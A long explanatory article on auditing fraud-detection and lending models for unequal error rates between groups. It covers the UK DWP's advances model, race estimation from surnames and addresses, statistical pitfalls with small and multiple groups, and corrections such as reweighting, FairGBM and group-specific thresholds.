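Honest couples face almost as many checks as honest single claimants, yet the checks on couples uncover a fifth as much fraud. The model makes 4 wrong flags for each correct one among single claimants, and about 20 among couples. If more than roughly 21% of its flags on single claimants were correct, the model would wrongly flag couples more often than single claimants, even though it flags couples less often overall.

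The model probably flags too many couples. To reach the same precision as for single claimants while catching the same 8 frauds, it would have to flag about 40 couples instead of 166. DWP's test measures only direction, so it can't distinguish a group that the model flags slightly less often from one it should flag far less often.

The model also passes the same test for the youngest claimants. Precision is higher for them, so there is a case for checking them more, but honest people aged 16 to 24 still receive perhaps 1.6 times as many wrong flags as those aged 35 to 44. Neither measure shows how common fraud is in any group, which is what DWP wants to infer from them. Estimating that requires a control sample broken down by group.

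DWP argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may look like an honest one from a particular group. This may well be true, and it would explain some of the gaps without implying that anyone in the group is dishonest. But the resemblance still harms the honest members of that group.

### What DWP's control sample could show

DWP already sends staff a random selection of requests that the model rated low risk, mixed with high-risk ones. According to DWP's public record of the model, from December 2025, staff receive no risk score and don't know that the model made the referral, so its flag can't sway them. This safeguard doesn't help claimants whom staff refuse for not producing the right document in time, and DWP counts those refusals as correct flags.

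DWP writes that the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is ambiguous. If half the sample were high-risk requests, they could be at most twice as likely to be fraudulent as the sample overall. The reported figure is 2.9 times, so DWP presumably takes the same fraction of each kind, which would make the sample mirror all requests.

In that case, the figure also gives a rough false negative rate. If flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely as the average request to be fraudulent, the share of fraud the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. The model flags under 6% of requests, so it catches at most about 17% of the fraud that staff would find if they reviewed every request. Its false negative rate is therefore at least about 83%.

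The savings are also modest. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, puts them at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. In 2020, the National Audit Office had reported around 100,000 fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. DWP says the model has helped to more than halve the problem since then, but Schofield attributes most of the improvement to the department's controls as a whole. The small savings weaken the argument that the model's benefits justify the gaps between groups.

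Schofield also told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. It infers that share from its wider fraud statistics. The department does run such checks on its main benefits. It samples claims in five or six benefits each year, and in 2025-26 the sampled benefits accounted for 91% of its benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office.

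The existing control sample could partly fill this gap. DWP has published a single figure from it, for all claimants together. Separate refusal rates for low-risk requests from UK and non-UK nationals, with the number of requests reviewed, would give false positive and false negative rates for each group. They would also show whether fraud is more common among requests from non-UK nationals, or whether the model flags them more often for no good reason.

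DWP defends its checks by saying they cause little delay. The median flagged request that staff approved was paid one day later than an unflagged one. But half of these claimants may have waited longer, and people who apply for an advance often need the money for food or rent. The median also leaves out anyone staff wrongly refused, although they can apply again.

### The promised retraining and the next model

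In July 2025 DWP promised to retrain the model and then remeasure the gaps by age and nationality. Retraining is more likely to help with age than with nationality. If flags on people aged 55 to 65 are seldom correct, a model trained on newer outcomes should learn to score that group lower. Precision is already nearly equal across nationality groups, so newer outcomes should not shift their scores in the same way. And because the model learns from past decisions on advances, any refusals that were harsher on foreign nationals would influence the new version too.

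DWP does not appear to have published any results from a retrained model. On 10 July 2026 its permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the correspondence on 3 September (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). Effectiveness is separate from fairness, since a model can find more fraud per check while the gap between groups stays just as wide.

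In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. After seeing classified information from DWP, it was satisfied that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor and that safeguards were in place (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The published account lists the July 2025 assessment as part of the evidence and gives no newer figures. Leaving nationality out of the inputs doesn't rule out unequal results, as the Dutch student-grant rules showed. If DWP's assurance also holds for the version it assessed in 2025, that version flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often without using their nationality.

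An MP then asked DWP for referral and outcome rates, by protected characteristic, for claims that AI had referred for investigation. In October 2026, DWP replied that it made no direct referrals of this kind and gave no rates (UK Parliament).

In November 2026, DWP was testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to IBTimes UK. The model could affect people who already depend on their monthly payments. In 2024-25, before this test, staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed under the programme were incorrect, compared with the 24% DWP had expected (National Audit Office). If DWP reviews some claims at random during the test and records each claimant's group, it can estimate the model's false positive and false negative rates for each group before deciding whether to use the model everywhere.

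## Missing group records and small groups

An auditor can't compare error rates between groups without knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations never recorded it. American lenders generally can't collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026). DWP does ask benefit claimants about their ethnicity, but too few of the people flagged by its advances model had answered to compare groups. Without these records, the auditor has to ask people directly, find the answer in someone else's records, or estimate it.

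### Asking people and linking records

Voluntary questions give a misleading result if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of the 10,000 honest people in group A and 10% of the 10,000 in group B. In group A, 60% of people answer the ethnicity question, whether or not the model flagged them. In group B, 60% of unflagged people answer but only 20% of flagged people do, perhaps because they distrust the agency. An auditor who relies on these answers sees 200 wrong flags among 5,600 honest people in group B, a rate of 3.6% compared with 5% in group A, and wrongly concludes that the model treats group B better.

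LinkedIn has survey answers on race from only about 6% of its American members. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that 34.6% of White members who answered held senior jobs, compared with an estimated 23.3% of all White members. LinkedIn tried to correct for such differences statistically. The corrected results showed the correct direction of the gaps, but their size was unreliable.

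Linking records lets an agency compare error rates between groups without asking people their ethnicity again. A statistics office that holds census answers can match the agency's cases to them by name and address, then send back each group's error rates without revealing anyone's ethnicity. Xin and colleagues recommend using trusted third parties like this as an alternative to estimating race.

Elzayn and colleagues note that other researchers had linked tax data to census records on race, but that legal and institutional constraints limited their own use of this method. Treasury staff instead matched tax returns to North Carolina's voter register, which records race. They worked separately from the main research team and left out all information about voting and party. They found a unique match for 47% of records, about 2.5 million. People who don't vote or have recently moved are probably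 harder to match, so the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population.

### Estimating race from a surname and address

When neither option is available, American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from census figures on the racial makeup of surnames and neighborhoods. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, and Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers provide for similar methods.

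The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product for every race)

In an invented example with only two groups, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 in every 10,000 White people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood proportions for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White. The probability that this person is Black is therefore 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00006), or 67%, up from 40% based on the surname alone.

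The rule assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near each other. Some versions also use first names. Elzayn and colleagues applied such a version to tax returns. It gave 77.0% of taxpayers a probability of being Black of 10% or less, and 4.4% a probability of 90% or more. The other 18.6% fell in between.

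### How an estimate can distort a gap

Assigning each person to their most likely group is the simplest way to use these probabilities, but it can greatly exaggerate the gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor neighbourhood, where 30% do. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but an auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group will measure a gap of 100 points.

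The measured gap can also be too small. Suppose an agency checks people in two districts of equal size. Group B makes up 30% of district 1 and 70% of district 2, and the auditor knows only where people live. The table shows how much more often the agency checks group B than group A, in percentage points, under four checking patterns.

| Whom the agency checks | True gap | Assigning everyone to the majority group | Weighting by probability | Fitting a line |
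|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of everyone in district 1, 4% in district 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| 2% of group A and 4% of group B in both districts | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| District 1: 2% of A, 3% of B. District 2: 3% of A, 4% of B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| District 1: 3% of A, 4% of B. District 2: 2% of A, 3% of B | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 |

Weighting by probability counts each person partly in both groups, so someone in district 1 counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. This mixes the groups and tends to make the gap look smaller. Fitting a line means plotting the share of people checked against the probability of belonging to group B, then drawing a line through the points and extending it from 0% to 100%. In the first row, the share checked rises by 2 points as the probability rises from 30% to 70%, so the full line rises by 5 points. This exaggerates the gap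 because it attributes the whole difference between districts to group membership.

Errors in both directions also appear in real data. Xin and colleagues linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose race they knew, to typical car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Using estimated race overstated the difference in premiums between Black and White people by 29%, but understated it by 6% for Hispanic people and 14% for Asian people. About 26% of the voters whom the method labelled Black belonged to another group. This mislabelling alone would have shrunk the measured gap for Black people, but the errors also depended on where people lived, which widened the gap by more than that.

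Research cited in *STRATA* (2025) found that errors in group labels biased measured gaps in small-business loan approval by up to 43%. Labelling more people correctly doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the gap, because the estimate depends on which people the method mislabels and how the organisation treated them.

### Bounds instead of one number

Elzayn and colleagues used two of these flawed estimates to bracket the true gap in tax audit rates between Black taxpayers and others. Weighting each taxpayer by the probability of being Black gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points, and fitting a line relating audits to that probability gave 1.34 points. These estimates imply that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

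The researchers proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates in a large sample if the probabilities are calibrated and two conditions hold on average:

- Among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black people at least as often as others.
- Among people of the same actual race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability at least as often as those with a lower one.

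The first three rows of the table satisfy the equivalent conditions for group B, and in these rows the true gap lies between the values in the last two columns or equals one of them. In the fourth row, the agency checks people in district 2 less often than people of the same group in district 1, which breaks the second condition. Both estimates then have the wrong sign.

Checking these conditions requires knowing some people's race, which the voter records provided. The records supported both conditions for taxpayers as a whole and for people claiming the EITC. For taxpayers who didn't claim it, the researchers couldn't confirm the second condition, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly above the supposed upper bound.

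The range from 0.81 to 1.34 exists because the race of most taxpayers is unknown, not because of sampling error, so more tax returns wouldn't narrow it. With 148 million returns, chance has almost no effect, and the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs only from 0.81 to 0.82. An earlier method makes fewer assumptions, but its bounds were too wide in this case to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

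### Measuring fairness on encrypted data

Even an estimate of someone's race is sensitive, and a company that stores one for every customer could misuse or leak it. Osoba and colleagues describe a LinkedIn system that measures gaps between racial groups without giving any team a readable list that pairs members' probable race with their results. The system splits the work between a testing team, which handles the race estimates, and a product team, which runs the model under test.

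1. The testing team calculates each member's probability of belonging to each of six racial groups, using surname and ZIP code. It adds the survey answers after randomly changing about 5% of them, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member answered.
2. Each team encrypts its member IDs with its own key, and the other team then encrypts them again. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member has the same doubly encrypted ID in both lists. The testing team uses these IDs to match the lists without being able to read them, then deletes them.
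3. The product team encrypts each member's result, such as 1 for a wrong flag and 0 otherwise. The encryption lets the testing team add results together, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them.
4. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group and adds up the products. It does this for every group.
5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides to get an average for each group.

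The testing team sees members' probabilities alongside their IDs at the start, but it deletes that list after encrypting it and never sees anyone's results. The product team sees its own members' results and the final averages, but not anyone's race probabilities. The average for a group is:

group average = sum of (probability × result) / sum of probabilities

A wrongly flagged member with a 67% probability of being Black counts as 0.67 of a wrong flag for Black members. Osoba and colleagues divide a total of these counts by everyone in the group and call the result a false positive rate, but with that denominator it is a false positive share. In their example, the share is 0.121% for White members and 0.126% for Black members.

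In a test on artificial data, the encrypted results were within 0.0003 of the known answers. This shows that the encryption does the arithmetic correctly, but it is only weak evidence of how accurately the system measures racial gaps. The researchers had made race unrelated to the results in the test data, so errors in the race estimates could not bias the answer as they can with real people.

LinkedIn used the system on two live ranking models and found no statistically significant differences between groups. This is only modest reassurance, because weighting by probability tends to shrink gaps and the confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about members' race. LinkedIn also counts a gap as significant only if the groups' intervals don't overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

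### What 50 people can show

Even with perfect records, a small group may contain too few people to give a useful error rate. If a model wrongly flags a share p of n honest people, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Honest people in the sample | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 1.7% to 18.3% |
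| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 9.2% to 10.8% |

A sample 100 times as large gives an interval a tenth as wide. The formula is also unreliable for counts as low as 5. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 4.3% to 21.4% for the group of 50, so the true rate could be less than half the measured rate or more than double it. Even if the model flagged none of the 50, its true false positive rate could be as high as 7%.

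An auditor can calculate in advance how many people a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, the auditor needs about 430 honest people in each group. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% requires about 8,100 in each group.

An agency that runs random checks can check more people from small groups, then adjust the overall figures to allow for this. It can also combine several months of data, provided that neither the model nor the claimants have changed much. Merging small groups is riskier, because a merged group can hide a problem that affects only one of the original groups. In one of its tests, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group to make gaps easier to detect.

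### Why testing many groups produces false alarms

At a 5% significance level, a test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a group that the model treats no differently from others. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age in data on the COMPAS reoffending score. If there were no real gaps, 58 tests would produce about three false alarms on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

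The strictest common remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, but this misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more sensitive and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses each test's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no real gap.

Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and accepts that 10% of the flagged groups may be false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 10%. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and every group before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.8%, and the others are all above 20%, the auditor flags four groups. An auditor who instead applied a 1% limit (10% divided by ten) to every group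 would flag only two.

To avoid flagging trivial gaps, Cherian and Candès also looked only for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. They limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 10%. To certify that a model performs adequately for a group, they required the error bounds for all groups to hold at the same time. This standard is stricter because wrongly clearing a model is worse than raising an unnecessary alarm.

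*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) provides separate tests for formal findings and early warnings. If a gap is exactly at the tolerated limit, the formal test wrongly reports a violation about 5% of the time in large samples. The most sensitive early-warning test does so about 13% of the time in the paper's examples, but it catches more real violations. A regulator deciding on a penalty should use the formal test, while an agency looking for problems in its own model may prefer the more sensitive one.

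The guarantee for testing many groups holds only if no one belongs to more than one group. It would cover testing Asian women and Asian men separately, but not testing both Asian women and all women.

Faster methods make it practical to test more groups. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated resampling that Cherian and Candès rely on, and report cutting computing time by several orders of magnitude. On the COMPAS data, their method found an unusually high rate of positive predictions for Black men under 25 and an unusually low rate for White women. These differences in positive prediction rates could partly reflect different rates of reoffending.

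### When two fair-looking comparisons hide a third

A model can have equal error rates for men and women, and for two ethnic groups, yet wrongly flag women from one of those groups far more often than anyone else. The invented example below covers 10,000 honest people.

| | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity A | 245 of 4,500 (5.4%) | 205 of 4,500 (4.6%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) |
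| Ethnicity B | 5 of 500 (1%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Total | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |

The model wrongly flags 9% of women of ethnicity B, nearly twice the overall rate of 5%. An auditor who looked only at the totals for each sex and each ethnicity would miss this, because every total is 5%. The total for ethnicity B includes men, who have a low rate, and the total for women includes a large number of women of ethnicity A, whose rate is below 5%.

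Testing every combination of groups soon leads to small samples. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 80 combinations, so 10,000 people would leave an average of 125 in each, and far fewer in some. It makes sense to choose the most important combinations in advance, such as those suggested by past complaints, and to treat the results of a wider search as leads to check further.

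Race estimates are also least reliable for some of the groups that need this kind of test. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared estimates based on name and address with the race that voters reported in six southern states. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women.

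Much of the difference comes from women taking their husband's surname, as many do. An Asian woman who marries a White man may have a surname that suggests she is White. These errors don't cancel out if women who marry outside their group differ from other women on the outcome being studied. In Dasanaike's data, a recent method for correcting biased race estimates nearly doubled the apparent gender gap in party support among Asian voters. An audit of a benefit model could go wrong in the same way if the model treats married and single claimants differently.

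Where records include earlier surnames, they help classify people by race or ethnicity. Dasanaike identified North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race whose surname matched their new one. Using the earlier surname raised the share correctly classified from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women. The method still misclassified about half of the Hispanic women and about 60% of the Asian women, so an auditor testing a model on a small group of this kind needs self-reported race or ethnicity for at least a sample of its members.

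## Changing the data, the training or the threshold

An organisation that finds a gap in error rates between groups can change the training data, the way the model learns from them, or the threshold it applies to the scores. All three corrections take the label as given, so they can't remove the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues reduced by replacing cost with illness as the label. Each correction also requires different records of people's group membership, so the records an organisation holds often determine which corrections it can use.

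| Correction | Group records needed for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Past cases | Before training |
| Constrained training | Past cases | During training |
| Choosing among trained models | Past cases set aside for comparing models | After training |
| Group-specific thresholds | Past cases and every new applicant | At every decision |
| Multicalibration | Past cases and every new applicant | At every decision |

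Testing whether any correction worked also takes group records, for cases that played no part in making it.

### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting, which Amsterdam has used on a welfare-fraud model, makes some training examples count for more than others. An example with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two identical examples. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published the standard formula in 2012:

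weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is in the data.

In an invented example, a bank has 100,000 past applications, 20,000 from people aged 50 or over and 80,000 from younger people. Fraud occurred in 2% of the older group's applications and 1% of the younger group's, making the overall rate 1.2%.

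| Group and label | Cases | Calculation | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, fraud | 400 | 0.2 × 0.012 / 0.004 | 0.600 | 240 |
| Older, honest | 19,600 | 0.2 × 0.988 / 0.196 | 1.008 | 19,760 |
| Younger, fraud | 800 | 0.8 × 0.012 / 0.008 | 1.200 | 960 |
| Younger, honest | 79,200 | 0.8 × 0.988 / 0.792 | 0.998 | 79,040 |

The weighted fraud rate is 1.2% in both groups, so age by itself no longer predicts fraud in the training data. The weights remove a false pattern if the original difference came from investigators checking older people more, but if the difference was real, the model learns to understate the risk on older people's applications.

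The difference in the real bank data may well be genuine, though older customers aren't to blame for it. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters pose as older people because banks offer older people larger credit lines.

Reweighting doesn't correct individual labels, so an honest older person whom the bank wrongly recorded as a fraudster is still labelled a fraudster, with a weight of 0.6. Reweighting also doesn't act directly on false positive rates, which can stay unequal if the other inputs are more informative for one group.

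In *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023) chose a weight for each case. They trained one model to predict fraud and another to predict the applicant's age group, then gave the most weight to applications that both models were unsure about. An application that clearly reveals someone's age could lead the fraud model to rely on age, so it got less weight. On real bank data, the method improved fairness by up to 40 percentage points and reduced the share of fraud caught by less than 1 point. It also did better than standard reweighting.

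That result is probably optimistic, because Pombal and colleagues tried many more settings of their own method than of the others and compared them all on the final test months. A bank would have to pick one setting before those months arrived.

Standard reweighting has done reasonably well elsewhere. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports that it narrowed most gaps on census income data across a range of thresholds, with little change in balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy among people with the condition and its accuracy among people without it). *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that constrained training usually offered better trade-offs than its own method of changing the data. But an organisation that corrects its data before sharing them doesn't have to trust whoever trains the model to do so.

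### Putting a limit on the gap into training

*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) adapts gradient boosting, a common method for fraud models. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, adding them one at a time so that each reduces the errors left by the earlier ones.

Ordinary training minimises a single quantity, the prediction loss. FairGBM also requires, for every group *b*, that

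highest false positive rate of any group − false positive rate of *b* ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap allowed. It turns this limit into a penalty:

loss + sum over groups of λ × (gap − ε)

Each λ acts as a price for exceeding the limit, and the training sets it as it goes along:

1. Every λ starts at zero, so the first tree is an ordinary one.
2. The algorithm measures the gaps. Where a gap exceeds the limit, it raises that λ in proportion to the excess. Where the gap is within the limit, it lowers λ, but never below zero.
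3. It adds a tree that reduces the loss and the penalty together, then goes back to step 2.

A false positive rate changes only when an honest person's score crosses the threshold. Most small adjustments to the scores leave it the same, so it can't show the algorithm which way to adjust them. In step 3, FairGBM therefore replaces the rate with a smooth substitute, log(1 + e^f), where *f* is an honest person's score before it is converted to a probability. The slope of this curve equals that probability. If older applicants have the highest false positive rate, the penalty pushes down the score of an honest older person with a predicted probability of 0.40 forty times as hard as that of one with 0.01. Step 2 still uses the real false positive rates.

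The bank also wanted to flag no more than 5% of honest applicants. Moving the threshold after training would have met that limit but could have reopened the gap, because the penalty works at only one threshold. Cruz and colleagues instead added the 5% limit as a condition of training, which shifts everyone's scores until the built-in threshold meets the limit.

Because the penalty depends on the difference between two rates, the algorithm can also reduce it by wrongly flagging a larger share of the honest people in the better-treated group.

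### Results on bank-account fraud

Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on the bank's real applications, using six months for training, one for choosing among models and one for the final test. They compared applicants under 50 with those aged 50 or over. The ratio in the table is the lower of the two groups' false positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. The researchers chose each model by a weighted average of fraud caught and this ratio.

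| Training method | Weight on fraud caught when choosing | Fraud caught | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 67.3% | 0.36 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 55.8% | 0.78 |
| FairGBM | 95% | 66.6% | 0.80 |
| FairGBM | 50% | 64.7% | 0.90 |
| Grid search, an earlier constrained method | 95% | 23.8% | 0.98 |

The two rows for a 95% weight show that FairGBM more than doubled the ratio and caught 0.7 percentage points less fraud, a drop small enough to be chance.

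If a fifth of honest applicants are 50 or over, as in the example above, and the bank wrongly flags 5% of all honest applicants, a ratio of 0.36 means that about 10.2% of honest older applicants and 3.7% of honest younger ones are wrongly flagged. At a ratio of 0.80, the rates are about 6.0% and 4.8%. Per 100,000 honest applicants, raising the ratio from 0.36 to 0.80 means wrongly flagging about 860 fewer older people and 860 more younger people, while the total stays at 5,000.

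These are very good results, but most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and they were testing their own method. The ratio of 0.80 also had a standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated selections, so a bank could easily end up with a less even model.

The second row shows what a bank can get by choosing among ordinary models, which is a poor trade-off in this case. This approach worked much better on census income data, where Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, found a model 44.8% fairer than the most accurate one and only 0.8% less accurate. Since developers usually train many versions anyway, comparing their gaps takes little extra work.

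Other researchers can test corrections on the artificial version of the bank data, which consists of six datasets of a million applications each. The best uncorrected models on the main dataset have a ratio of about 0.3. The other five datasets change the conditions. In one, fraud is about five times as common in one age group as in the other. In two more, the difference between the groups disappears after the first six months. Jesus and colleagues tested only uncorrected models, but they found that the best ones on the main dataset were not always the best on the others, and that models caught less fraud when the patterns changed. A correction fitted to the first six months could also go out of date, much as corrections fitted to one hospital's X-rays often failed at another.

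Using only two broad age groups may also hide differences within them. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) used nine age bands from the main dataset. Its correction generally reduced bias in one type of model, but significant bias remained.

### A different threshold for each group

The simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each age group without changing the model. The bank takes past cases with known ages and outcomes, tries a range of thresholds in each group, and picks the ones that would flag the same share of honest people in every group. The table shows this for the 100,000 applications from the reweighting example, using invented error rates close to those in the real data.

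| Thresholds | Refuse older people at a risk of | Refuse younger people at a risk of | Honest older people flagged | Honest younger people flagged | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 4% | 4% | 1,960 (10%) | 2,930 (3.7%) | 812 of 1,200 |
| Equal false positive rates | 6.5% | 2.5% | 980 (5%) | 3,960 (5%) | 792 of 1,200 |
| Raised for older people only | 6.5% | 4% | 980 (5%) | 2,930 (3.7%) | 760 of 1,200 |

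Equalising the rates costs the bank 20 frauds, and the total number of wrong flags hardly changes.

The legal objection is that the bank now treats individuals differently because of their group. It accepts a 55-year-old with a 5% risk of fraud and refuses a 35-year-old with a 3% risk, who would have got the account if she had been older. Discrimination laws often forbid treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, even if doing so evens out an average. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on hiring tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Rules on age are often looser.

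This objection applies less to reweighting and constrained training. If group membership is not an input, two applicants with identical details get identical scores, even though the developers used group records to build the model.

Separate thresholds are easier to defend when random checks show that, because of biased records, the same score reflects different levels of risk in different groups. Using them can then restore a common standard of risk.

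Equalising false negative rates as well is harder. A threshold gives each group one pair of error rates, and often no two thresholds give both groups the same pair. The bank may then have to make worse decisions for the group it predicts better, for instance by flagging some people at random. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to allow a small gap *r* instead. Their method minimises

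cost of a wrong flag × P(honest) × FPR + cost of a missed fraud × P(fraud) × FNR

while keeping the groups' false positive rates within *r* of each other, and their false negative rates too. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points was enough to avoid random decisions.

### Whether more complicated methods do better

Hundreds of papers have proposed improvements on simple threshold adjustment. André Cruz, who led the work on *FairGBM*, and Moritz Hardt later tested whether those methods were better and concluded that earlier comparisons had often been unfair. A new method might start from a more accurate model, or be allowed a small gap in error rates between groups while the threshold method had to close the gap completely.

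To remove the first problem, Cruz and Hardt reset each corrected model's thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then picked the model with the best scores, adjusted its thresholds by group, and compared the result with every other model at the same gap between groups. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from the US Census Bureau and one from a health survey. Threshold adjustment matched or beat every method they tested, including FairGBM.

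This fits an earlier proof, reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), that when false positive rates must be equal, the best decision rule is always a separate threshold for each group. The proof assumes accurate risk estimates, so a better model still helps. On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores.

Cruz and Hardt measured performance by overall accuracy, which is nearly useless when 1% of applicants are fraudsters, and none of their datasets involved fraud. *FairGBM* did not include group-specific thresholds in its bank test. It is therefore still unknown whether FairGBM's training method or group-specific thresholds would catch more fraud at the same gap in error rates between groups.

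Later tests mostly support threshold adjustment, with some exceptions. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on artificial records with random noise added to protect privacy. Correcting the finished predictions generally gave the best trade-offs. Reweighting reliably narrowed gaps but reduced accuracy somewhat, while constrained training maintained accuracy but narrowed gaps less.

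*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) appears to contradict this. On census income data, adjusting the predictions gave 80.25% accuracy, while a fairness penalty in training gave 83.31% with almost the same gap in error rates between groups. But adjusting the predictions also gave a much lower AUROC (84% compared with 90%), so the two methods may not have started from equally good scores, which is one of the flaws Cruz and Hardt had warned about.

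*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows that adjusting thresholds can widen the gap in flag rates between groups. Narla used a popular software tool to equalise flag rates in eight evaluations, in areas such as lending, criminal justice and health. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it had been large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been close to zero.

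Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. One test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measured gap depended on them. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the tool narrowed 13 of the 14 gaps. In the remaining case, Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records used to train the model, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on separate records, it fell to 0.007.

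A correction can also help the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six ways of correcting vendor-controlled early warning systems that the buyer can't retrain. Adjusting a single shared threshold had little effect. Two methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, and so favoured a group that already had an advantage.

Combining methods rarely helps. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) found that constraining training and then adjusting the outputs usually gave results between those of the two methods alone. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that existing corrections tend to move unfairness from one measure to another, as expected from the impossibility theorems.

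### Calibration across overlapping groups

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2018. It requires a score to be calibrated within every one of a long list of groups, including groups that overlap, such as women, older people and older women. For every group *g* on the list and every score *s*:

| P(condition \| score = *s*, group *g*) − *s* | ≤ a small tolerance

The algorithm searches for a group in which the true rate among people with the same score differs from that score by more than the tolerance. It changes those people's scores to the true rate and repeats the search until no such group is left.

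Suppose a model gives 2,000 applicants a score of 10%. Of these, 500 are older women and 500 are younger men, both groups with a fraud rate of 4%, while 500 are older men and 500 are younger women, both with a rate of 16%. The rate is 10% among women, men, older people and younger people, so an ordinary check finds nothing wrong. If the list of groups includes older women, the algorithm lowers their score to 4%. The older people still scored at 10% are then all men, whose rate is 16%, so the algorithm raises their score. It then corrects the scores of younger women and younger men in the same way.

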